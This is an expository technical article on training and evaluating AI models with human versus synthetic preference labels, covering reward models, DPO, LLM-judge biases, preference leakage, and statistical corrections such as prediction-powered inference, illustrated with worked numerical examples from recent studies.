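Many requests to a chatbot or an image generator have more than one acceptable answer, so developers often train these models on comparisons. A preference example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which one the labeller chose. Two correct answers may differ in length or tone, so the choice reflects taste as well as fact. When a model does the labelling, its labels can be very consistent and still differ from the preferences of the people it stands in for.

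### From choices to a trained model

A reward model gives each response a score. Unlike the process reward models described earlier, it usually scores the whole response and not each step. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a labeller prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The loss on one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. If the chosen response scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the lower-scoring response, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the labeller chooses.

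Training raises the scores of the responses that labellers tend to choose. If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, the average loss is lowest when its score is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the second's. If an LLM judge picks the first response 40% of the time, the loss is lowest when the difference is −0.41, so the reward model ranks the second response higher.

Developers then use the scores to train a policy, the model that writes the responses or, in robotics, chooses the actions. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much training has changed the logarithm of its probability,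 multiplied by a constant β. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowered the other's by 2. The difference in scores is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47.

### Consistent judges with different priorities

Two LLM judges can agree on how two responses differ and still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs and also compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. It set aside two judges whose answers depended heavily on which response came first. When two of the other 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, all 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found plan A more insightful,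 but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Estimates from different halves of a judge's choices were consistent (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Reference labels also differ, with wordier responses tending to win in one dataset and lose in another.

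When two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate. Some of the conflicting choices must therefore involve a mistake about the facts, not just a difference in taste.

Predicting one person's taste is even harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an LLM saw some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions and predicted the rest with 61.6% accuracy. It did better than chance for 79.2% of buyers, but the researchers considered it too inaccurate to replace human evaluation.

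Human preference labels can also be unreliable, and researchers often don't report how reliable the labels are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major papers on training with human feedback didn't report agreement between annotators.

### A simulated robot and a human crowd

Robotics researchers used synthetic preference labels before LLM judges became common. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) compared such labels with those of a human crowd. A simulated robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. The synthetic labeller scored two clips of the robot with a hand-written reward function and chose the one with the higher total. For the human labels, 50 people compared each pair of clips and could call a tie, and the majority's choice became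 the label.

The researchers trained a reward model and a policy on each kind of label, collecting ten rounds of 100 labels during the first 190,000 of 500,000 training steps. They measured each policy's reward under the hand-written reward function as a fraction of the reward earned by a policy trained directly on that function.

| Task | Label agreement, round one | After round one: human labels | After round one: synthetic labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: synthetic labels |
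| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In round one, the human and synthetic labellers saw the same clips. They agreed least on running, yet the two running policies were the most alike. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the scores from human and synthetic labels differed by at most 0.02 on any task.

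Policies can perform alike even when their labels don't agree strongly, because a reward model learns from many comparisons. If the labellers disagree mostly about clips that are almost equally good, a reward model trained on either set of labels can still learn that staying upright is better than falling over. Ties also lower the agreement figure, because the crowd often saw no difference between two clips while the synthetic labeller always preferred one.

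Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties explain why human labels gave better policies after round one. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a tie pulls the two clips' scores closer together, while a firm choice pushes them apart even if one clip is only slightly better. But the result on running may have been close simply because running is the hardest task. After so little training, even the policy trained directly on the reward function had probably learned very little.

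The similarity ended after the last round of labels, when the policies trained on synthetic labels outperformed those trained on human labels on all three tasks. The researchers conclude that people could no longer guide the robot well once its behaviour was close to the target. Another possible explanation is that people shared a preference that the reward function didn't reward, since agreement within the crowd had risen from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45.

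The test can't settle this, because it scores policies with the same function that produced the synthetic labels, and no people judged the finished policies. The robot that learned to walk from human labels sometimes ran, with both feet off the ground, which gives some support to the researchers' explanation.

Training on the pairs people agreed on most did not help either. After round one, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, while 100 random pairs gave 0.66 and 0.87. Leaving out the ambiguous pairs may have removed useful information about which behaviours are equally good.

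### Human votes, Gemini's labels and learned weights

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic labels for chatbot answers. The human labels were 155,577 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and the synthetic labels were the choices Google's Gemini 3 Flash made between the same pairs of answers. Gemini matched the vote 68.1% of the time.

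That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two visitors agree. Suppose that in every pair of answers, 70% of visitors prefer the same one. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single visitor's vote 70% of the time, while two visitors would match each other only 58% of the time. A judge with 68% agreement could therefore have very ordinary preferences or unusual ones.

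The researchers trained small reward models on 45,000 human votes, on Gemini's labels for 110,000 other pairs, and on both sets together. They tested the models on 547 held-out votes about specialised, expert-level prompts. When every training example counted equally, the models trained on human votes had the lowest loss, those trained on both sets came second, and those trained only on Gemini's labels came last, despite having more than twice as many labels as those trained on human votes.

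They then learned a weight for each training example. The method trains a reward model, measures its loss on a separate target set of 3,000 expert votes, and calculates how a small change in each example's weight would have changed that loss. It raises the weights of examples that reduce the loss, lowers the weights of those that increase it, and repeats. With learned weights, the mixture performed best, ahead of the human votes alone, and Gemini's labels performed much closer to the human votes. So whether adding synthetic labels helped depended on how the researchers combined them with the human votes.

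Several features of the test favour the human votes. The expert votes used for testing came from Chatbot Arena, as did the human training votes, so the two groups of labellers were similar. The loss also depends on both the model's confidence and which answer it ranks higher. If 70% of voters prefer an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.93, although both rank the same answer higher. Gemini's labels may have made the reward model too confident without making it worse at predicting which answer most people prefer.

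The learned weights have their own advantage, because they depend on 3,000 additional human labels. A fair comparison would let the other models train on those labels too. Driss and colleagues did this in a second test, on preferences about science, mathematics and coding (STEM), where the labels came from experts or answer checks. Learning the weights from 250 STEM pairs and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all the pairs. The other training data in that experiment were human votes, so the result may not hold for Gemini's labels.

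The STEM test shows how poorly one set of human labels can transfer to another. Training on all 155,577 human votes gave a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from giving both answers an even chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The prompts changed along with the labellers, so the labels are only part of the reason for the poor transfer. The test does not rank human and synthetic sources, because the researchers trained only on human votes.

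### Correcting synthetic choices with a few human ones

Learned weights change how much each example counts. Pham and colleagues instead correct the DPO loss for image generators, using a small random sample of pairs with human labels. Let L be the loss on one pair. Their debiased loss is

average of L(synthetic label) over all pairs + average of [L(human label) − L(synthetic label)] over the human-labelled pairs

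The second average estimates how far the synthetic labels distort the loss. Suppose that in four similar pairs of pictures, people would always choose the photograph, but the synthetic labeller always chooses the painting. A photograph is labelled 1 and a painting 0, and people have labelled only one pair. Pooling that label with the synthetic labels for the other three pairs gives an average of (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, so the generator learns to favour paintings. Because people labelled one pair in four, the debiased loss multiplies the correction by four. The average becomes (4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, the same as if people had labelled all four pairs.

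If the labeller's labels always match people's, the two losses in the bracket are equal and the correction is zero. The method then has no advantage over ordinary DPO on all the labels.

The researchers tested it on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, keeping 1,250 human labels and replacing the rest with choices by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen agreed with people on about 83% of pairs in Pick-a-Pic and 93% in HPDv2. The table gives the improvement over uncorrected DPO on the same mixture of labels, for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

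| Automatic measure | Pick-a-Pic (83%), SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic (83%), SDXL | HPDv2 (93%), SD1.5 | HPDv2 (93%), SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| HPSv3 | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| ImageReward, share of prompts ranked first | +2.95 points | +2.33 points | +2.05 points | +2.69 points |

For PickScore and HPSv3, the gains were much smaller on the dataset where Qwen agreed more with people, as the theory predicts. For ImageReward, the gains were about the same size on both datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts and pictures, so agreement may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

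Xia and colleagues developed a similar correction for language models. It also handles human labels collected on another model's responses, by giving more weight to pairs the model being trained would be likely to write.

### What automatic preference scores leave unproved

PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward are models trained on people's preferences. Their scores are predictions of human choices, so they are synthetic labels by the definition used here. A higher score means the scoring model predicts that people will like a generator's pictures more, but that model may share errors with the labels used to train the generator.

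Which training labels are best depends on the measure. On Pick-a-Pic with SD1.5, training on the 1,250 human labels alone scored higher than training on the uncorrected mixture on PickScore, 21.76 to 21.71. The mixture scored higher on HPSv3, 5.07 to 4.99, and on ImageReward it ranked first on 19.4% of prompts, compared with 16.0% for the human labels.

A scoring model trained on human votes may not rank systems as people do. Driss and colleagues used reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes to rank chatbots absent from the training data. The Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.54 in one test and had a median of 0.83 in nine further tests. Learning weights for this task raised the median to 0.95.

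Pham and colleagues also ran a blind comparison in which about 20 people judged roughly 800 pairs of pictures for each pair of methods. The results for general preference, excluding ties, were as follows.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All human labels against the uncorrected mixture | 56.3% | 51.5% to 60.9% |
| Corrected mixture against the uncorrected mixture | 54.1% | 50.4% to 57.7% |
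| All human labels against the corrected mixture | 54.0% | 50.1% to 57.9% |

This is stronger evidence than the automatic scores, because people judged the results of changing three quarters of the training labels. They preferred the generator trained entirely on human labels, and the correction reversed part of the drop in preference. However, the corrected mixture scored higher on PickScore than all-human labels did in three of the four settings. The margins in the human judgments are small, and the experiment doesn't include a generator trained only on Qwen's labels.

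In work on language models, Xia and colleagues report that their corrected methods perform almost as well as training on all the available clean labels for sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. Where human labels were unavailable, they used another model's judgements instead, so those results don't establish what people would prefer.

### Judges that favour related students

The risk is greater when the judge is related to the student's teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs.

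The researchers measured how much a student's win rate rises when its own teacher is the judge, relative to its average under the two teachers being compared. Suppose student A wins 60% of its comparisons with student B when A's teacher judges and 40% when B's teacher judges, so each judge ranks its own student first. A's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The same is true of B, so the preference leakage score, which is the average of the two students' increases, is 20%.

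| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large whenever Gemini was one of the two teachers, but almost absent between GPT-4o and LLaMA. A score near zero only means that the two judges favoured their own students no more than each other's, so they could still share a preference that people don't have.

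The effect also appears when the judge is a different model related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 19.3% in a test where one model had inherited from the other through training, and 8.9% when the teacher and judge were different models from the same series. The effect grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mixture and was strongest on subjective questions. It was also larger in smaller students, perhaps because they mainly picked up their teacher's format and style.

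Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks in this experiment, has a reported Spearman correlation of 96.7% with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard prompts. Yet leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard reached 37.1% for the Qwen students. As with the search systems, a comparison can still be biased when one system is related to the judge, even if agreement is good over many models.

Li and colleagues did not use human judgements in the main experiment, so it can't show which judge was closer to people's preferences. They also gave students the teachers' full answers, from which the students could learn wording and layout. Training only on a teacher's choices between existing answers might produce a smaller effect.

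The source of the training data can also change how a judge behaves. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions written by people, by one model or by several models. Fine-tuning reduced the models' preference for their own text when they acted as judges, most with human answers and least with answers from a single model.

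## Measuring the mismatch and correcting for it

Many of the studies described so far lack a measurement needed to separate the effect of the training labels from that of the test labels. Sharma and colleagues tested each student only on labels from its own source, and Pham and colleagues had no generator trained only on Qwen's labels. A team can avoid such gaps by planning its comparison in advance.

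### Two training sources and two test sources

To isolate the effect of the label source, a team can have both sources label the same training and test items, train one model on each set of training labels, and score each model against both sets of test labels. Pavlovic and colleagues obtained all four scores for LeNet on the digits that annotators read differently.

| | Synthetic test labels | Human test labels |
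| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on synthetic labels | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Trained on human soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% |

The 88.0% and the 65.1% measure how well LeNet can learn each source's labels, whether or not those labels are right. The other two scores measure how much of that accuracy remains when the test labels come from the other source.

Subtracting within a column compares the two training targets on the same test labels and gives the leads G_S (28.6 points) and G_H (−8.8). Subtracting within a row shows how the same network's score changes with the test labels. Switching from synthetic to human test labels lowers the score of the network trained on synthetic labels by 31.7 points and raises the other network's by 5.7.

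The difference between the two leads, 37.4 points, measures how much the models' scores benefit from testing on labels from the same source as their training labels. If it were zero, the synthetic test would give the right lead even if its scores were wrong. Comparing 88.0% with 65.1% changes both the training and test labels, so it can't show which network people would find more accurate.

Both models need the same starting point, number of labels and training settings. Each also needs several training runs, because in Lu and Smith's experiment on tweets, accuracy varied more between runs than between the two labellers. Synthetic labels are cheaper, so a team may also want to compare the two sources at equal cost, which requires an additional run with unequal numbers of labels.

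### How the comparison goes wrong

If the two sources label different items, a difference in how hard the items are can look like a difference in the labels. This is why the 13-point gap on car adverts was hard to interpret. The same problem arises in training when one source has labelled easier or more varied examples.

Human labels also lose their independence if annotators see the LLM's suggestions first, as the experiment with vaccination quotations showed. This brings the scores in the table's human column closer to those in the synthetic column and can hide a ranking reversal.

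A less obvious problem is choosing which version of a model to keep. Burns and colleagues found that training for too long can make a student less accurate. A team that uses synthetic validation labels may miss this decline and keep a later version whose accuracy on human labels has fallen from, say, 80% to 76%. The 76% then reflects the late stopping as well as the training labels. The team can avoid this by fixing the length of training in advance or by choosing every model's settings on the same human validation labels. But if it will have only synthetic labels in practice, it should expect 76% accuracy.

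### What to report

An overall agreement rate doesn't show how synthetic labels differ from human ones. The labeller in the earlier example agreed with people on 80% of a balanced test set, but all of its errors were toxic comments labelled as harmless, and it missed 40% of the toxic comments this way. A table that counts each combination of human and synthetic label would show this pattern.

Readers also need the share of disputed items and each model's accuracy on them, since these determine whether the models' ranking can reverse. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of that accuracy. If 15% of items are disputed, a sample of 100 doubly labelled items includes only about 15 on which to measure it.

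When an LLM judge marks answers right or wrong, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting, separately for each model, how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. Youden's J is the sum of these two rates minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

The lead itself needs a confidence interval that accounts for both models having answered the same items. Each item counts as 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of items. For the news site's classifiers, A was right on 830 of the 1,000 comments by the human labels and B on 880. If A alone was right on 40 and B alone on 90, the standard error is 1.1 points, and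 the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 2.8 to 7.2 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of comments would give a wider interval, from 1.9 to 8.1 points. Fiedler also recommends drawing each item together with both models' results when estimating intervals by resampling.

When many systems are compared, rank agreement among the leading candidates matters more than agreement over the whole list, as the search campaigns showed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found the same with 35 versions of a coding agent that fixes software faults. Kendall's tau between the rankings from three LLM judges and the ranking from automatic software tests was 0.71 to 0.79. Li then checked whether each judge and the tests gave the same verdict (better, worse or inconclusive) on 20 upgrades from one version to another. They differed in 11 of 60 cases, and in eight of these the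 judge found a significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. Software tests are also a synthetic source, so these results measure agreement with the tests and not with people.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

A team might hope to skip human test labels by first showing that an LLM labels as well as a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) give a procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which requires at least three annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 items.

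1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the LLM and the share who agree with the excluded person.
2. Calculate how often the LLM's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the LLM's. A tie counts for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's percentage is significantly above the person's percentage minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the higher cost of human labels.
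4. Do the same for every other annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Accept the LLM if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the LLM agrees better with the rest of the group on 8 of 100 items, the excluded annotator does so on 10, and they tie on 82. The LLM is then at least as good on 90% of items and the person on 92%. With a margin ε of 0.10, the LLM's percentage has to be significantly above 82%. The difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction in step 4. By design, the margin lets an LLM win even if it is slightly worse than a person. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 passed on eight of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried.

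Equivalence testing instead checks whether an LLM can take a person's place without changing how much the group agrees. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human annotators, then recalculate it with the LLM's labels in place of one person's, repeating this for each person. To estimate uncertainty, they resample the items several hundred times, using the same resampled items for every version of the group.

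The last step tests for equivalence instead of difference. A team chooses the largest change in alpha it would tolerate, for example 0.05 in either direction. It then tests whether the change is above −0.05 and whether it is below 0.05, and concludes that the LLM is equivalent to people only if both tests succeed. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary test is much weaker evidence of equivalence, because a small sample alone can produce that result. He and colleagues established equivalence on MovieLens, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, which concerns the truth of political statements (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result leaves open whether the LLM differs from people.

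An LLM can pass both tests and still reverse a ranking. In the worked example from the theory section, the LLM's labels differ from the human reference labels on 15% of items, and model A leads B by 7.7 points on the synthetic labels but trails by 4.3 on the human ones. If a human annotator also differed from the reference on 15% of items, but at random, testing on that annotator's labels would shrink B's lead from 4.3 points to about 3.0 and keep the order. The LLM is as close to the reference as this annotator, so it should pass with enough items. But its errors coincide with A's, and neither test can detect this because neither involves the models being compared.

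### Correcting the lead with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many synthetic labels with a small random sample of items that people have labelled as well. Let D_S be the result of one item on synthetic labels, again 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Let D_H be the result of the same item on human labels. For every item,

D_H = D_S + (D_H − D_S)

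so the averages satisfy the same equation. The team can estimate the two terms on the right from different numbers of items:

estimated lead on human labels = average D_S over many items + average (D_H − D_S) over the doubly labelled items

The second average is the correction, which Pham and colleagues applied to a training loss. In the worked example, the synthetic lead is 7.7 points. Items where the two labels agree add nothing to the correction, and on disputed items D_H = −D_S, so the correction is 2 × 0.15 × (0.20 − 0.60), or −12.0 points. The corrected lead is 7.7 − 12.0 = −4.3 points, which puts B ahead.

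The correction is right on average only if the items labelled by both people and the LLM are representative of the rest. If a team asks people to label only the items the LLM was unsure about, it will misestimate the gap between human and LLM labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work of this kind assumes that earlier human preferences don't affect what gets labelled. It develops a method for websites where earlier votes influence which two chatbots people compare next.

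The full correction can be less precise than ignoring the synthetic labels. In the worked example, if A's and B's errors are independent within the agreed items and within the disputed ones, exactly one model is right on 19.6% of agreed items and 56% of disputed ones, or 25.1% of all items. The variance of D_H is therefore 0.251 − 0.043², or 0.249, and the standard error from 1,000 human labels alone is √(0.249 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. D_H − D_S is 2 or −2 on 56% of disputed items (8.4% of all items) and zero on the rest. Its variance is 4 × 0.084 − 0.12², or 0.322, so the corrected lead has a standard error of 1.8 points with the same 1,000 human labels and unlimited synthetic ones.

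*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, λ, on the synthetic labels:

estimated lead = λ × average D_S over many items + average (D_H − λD_S) over the doubly labelled items

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it applies the full correction. It is right on average at any fixed λ. With unlimited synthetic labels, the estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of D_H and D_S divided by the variance of D_S, which in the example is 0.086 / 0.245 = 0.35.

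| Method | Standard error of the lead | Human labels needed for the same precision without synthetic ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 1.8 points | about 770 |
| Best weight (λ = 0.35) | 1.5 points | about 1,140 |

Unlimited synthetic labels therefore help only as much as about 140 extra human labels, because they often favour the wrong model. Exactly one model is right on 25.1% of items, made up of 16.7% where the human and synthetic labels favour the same model and 8.4% where they favour opposite models. The correlation between D_H and D_S is therefore only 0.35.

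If only 3% of items were disputed and nothing else changed, that correlation would be 0.84. With the best weight, 1,000 human labels would then give as precise an estimate as nearly 3,400 would alone. But 3% is below the 4.8% at which the order reverses in this example, so A would lead on both sets of labels. The synthetic labels save little human effort when the team most needs to check for a reversal.

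For a classification task, a team can save more labeling by choosing which items people label. When A and B give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a human label for that item can't affect the lead. Here they give different answers on 25.1% of items. Using the 1,000 human labels on a random sample of those items, and the remaining items only to measure how often the models differ, reduces the standard error to 0.8 points. That is as precise as about 4,000 human labels on randomly chosen items, and it needs no synthetic labels. However, this method estimates only the lead, not either model's accuracy. It also doesn't help with essays or computer programs, where two models' outputs are almost never identical.

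### A limit on the savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much synthetic labels can improve the estimate of a single model's score. Suppose each answer is graded right or wrong, n randomly chosen answers have human labels, and ρ is the correlation between human and synthetic grades. Any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box is then at most as precise as using n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone, however many synthetic labels it adds. PPI with the best weight reaches this limit when synthetic labels are unlimited.

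They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge grades correctly at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, synthetic labels can reduce the number of human labels a team needs by at most half.

A high agreement rate between a judge and human graders doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge misgrades 10 of the answers, the judge is most useful when it rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Even then, only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. ρ² is 0.44, and each human label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. A judge that accepts every answer also grades 90 of the 100 correctly, but it saves no human labels because its grades contain no information about which answers are wrong.

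The condition covers the case that matters most to developers, a new model that may be better than any available judge. It also explains how a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider two-class classifiers that are right wherever the judge is right and also on some items where it is wrong. The more accurate such a classifier is, the more often it disagrees with the judge, so the judge's labels rank the classifiers in exactly the reverse order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as labels strongly disturbed the ranking of the ten best models, although 79% of those answers were correct.

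In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the value of a human label more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4's judgements sometimes came close to doubling it but never did. Using the judge's probabilities instead of firm grades helped somewhat.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, human labels can be worth up to four times as much. Choosing which items to label can also help, for example by labelling only those on which two classifiers disagree.

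The correction usually saves fewer human labels when comparing two models than when scoring one. In the worked example, with the best weight, each human label is worth about 1.3 labels for estimating either model's accuracy, but only 1.14 for estimating the gap between them. Li found the same pattern on AgentRewardBench, where experts judged whether four web agents completed their tasks. The average factor was 1.64 for one agent's success rate and 1.30 for the difference between two agents. With 80 expert-labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference was 15.8 points wide using expert labels alone, 17.6 with the full correction and 13.8 with the best weight. For the coding agents, the factor for differences was only 1.08.

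Li explains that two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Those tasks cancel out when the agents are compared, so a judge's ability to grade them doesn't help the comparison. The judges were also worse at grading tasks where only one agent succeeded, accepting 21.8% of the failed attempts, compared with 13.0% when both agents failed.

Model votes also do little to reduce the number of human votes needed to compare chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as human voters in 68.34% of comparisons. If GPT-5.2 and the human voters each pick the first answer half the time, their choices have a correlation of 0.37, and adding the model's votes makes each human vote as informative as at most 1.16 human votes alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tried corrections on pairs of chatbots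 using a tenth of the votes as human labels, which was about 49 votes for Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 49 votes, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 7.1 points. Having 1.16 times as many votes would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

Even a modest saving in human labels can improve a ranking of several models. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) used PPI in *AutoEval Done Right* to rank five image classifiers on ImageNet, with each classifier's own confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This improved precision about as much as adding 50% more human labels would have. The method estimates all the models' errors together, because models tested on the same items tend to be overrated or underrated together. Models with overlapping confidence intervals count as tied. With the best weight, the rankings had fewer ties and were closer to the true order.

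### Why each model needs its own correction

It would be cheaper to measure a judge's errors once and reuse them for every model. The usual formula for this, which epidemiologists developed for medical tests, is

corrected accuracy = (share of answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / J

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. When it accepts 72% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 70%. Suppose a second model is also right 70% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge accepts 36% of them. The judge then accepts 73.8% of its answers, and the same formula gives 73%. The correction widens the false gap between the two models from 1.8 points to 3.

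This goes badly wrong when J is small. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with a known answer key, and Gemma 3 12B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

PPI with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The order is right, but the lead is three times too large, and its 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7 points) excludes the true value. PPI is right on average over random samples, so the error may have arisen because the labelled questions were not typical of the rest. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when J is low, and not searching for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

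In Li's tests, reusing another agent's correction was also worse on average than making no correction. On AgentRewardBench, it raised the average error in the estimated difference between two agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. For the coding agents, reusing the previous version's correction raised the error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

One of Li's cases shows how a judge's errors can depend on the model being judged. Two customer-service agents, one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other GPT-4o, handled requests to a simulated shop. An automatic check of the shop's database put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind, while GPT-6 Sol as the judge put it 17.8 points ahead. The shop's rules told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often broke this rule and GPT-4o rarely did, but the database check didn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of the Claude conversations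 that passed the database check but that it rejected. The judge and the database check were partly measuring different things, and a correction estimated on GPT-4o's conversations would not have accounted for Claude's frequent violations.

Correcting a judge for an assumed bias is risky for a similar reason. LLM judges often favour long answers, so developers may adjust the scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. People also tended to rate the longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79. Adjusting for length lowered the method's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. PPI avoids this mistake because it estimates the bias from human labels, but it also carries over any errors in those labels.

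### Larger savings when estimating something else

*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The paper uses the method to estimate regression coefficients between properties of a text, not to compare models. For example, it estimates how much expressions of uncertainty affect the perceived politeness of online requests, and how politicians' ideology relates to the subjects of their bills.

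The method uses two kinds of synthetic data. GPT-4o labels real texts that people haven't labelled, and it also writes and labels a new text based on each real one. The method estimates the coefficient separately from each kind of data, then uses the texts with human labels to measure how strongly the errors of the synthetic estimates are correlated with those of the human estimate. If the errors are correlated, the much larger synthetic sample helps to correct the human estimate. If they are unrelated, the method gives the synthetic data no weight, and with enough data it is no worse than using human labels alone.

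Each new text must be based on a particular real one, because this links the two sets of errors. Treating unrelated generated texts as additional real ones would bias the result unless GPT-4o imitated real texts perfectly.

Byun and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with two kinds of regression each. It had the lowest average squared error in all eight cases, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Using the generated texts as well gave better results than using GPT-4o's labels for real texts alone, but adding them to an adapted version of PPI made little or no difference. The method's guarantees hold only for large samples, so the intervals may be too narrow when there are very few human labels.

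Saving half of the labels makes each remaining one as useful as two, so the reported savings are not far above Dorner and colleagues' limit. They don't contradict it, because the limit applies to a model's average score when the judge is no better than the model, and a regression on texts doesn't score a model. The method also uses several predictions for each text, while the limit assumes a single grade for each answer.

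Byun and colleagues did not use their method to compare two models. It could be adapted for that, but the synthetic results would still have to correlate with the human ones across items, and in the worked example they do so only weakly. Generated texts would help only if they provided information about the human labels that the existing synthetic labels do not.
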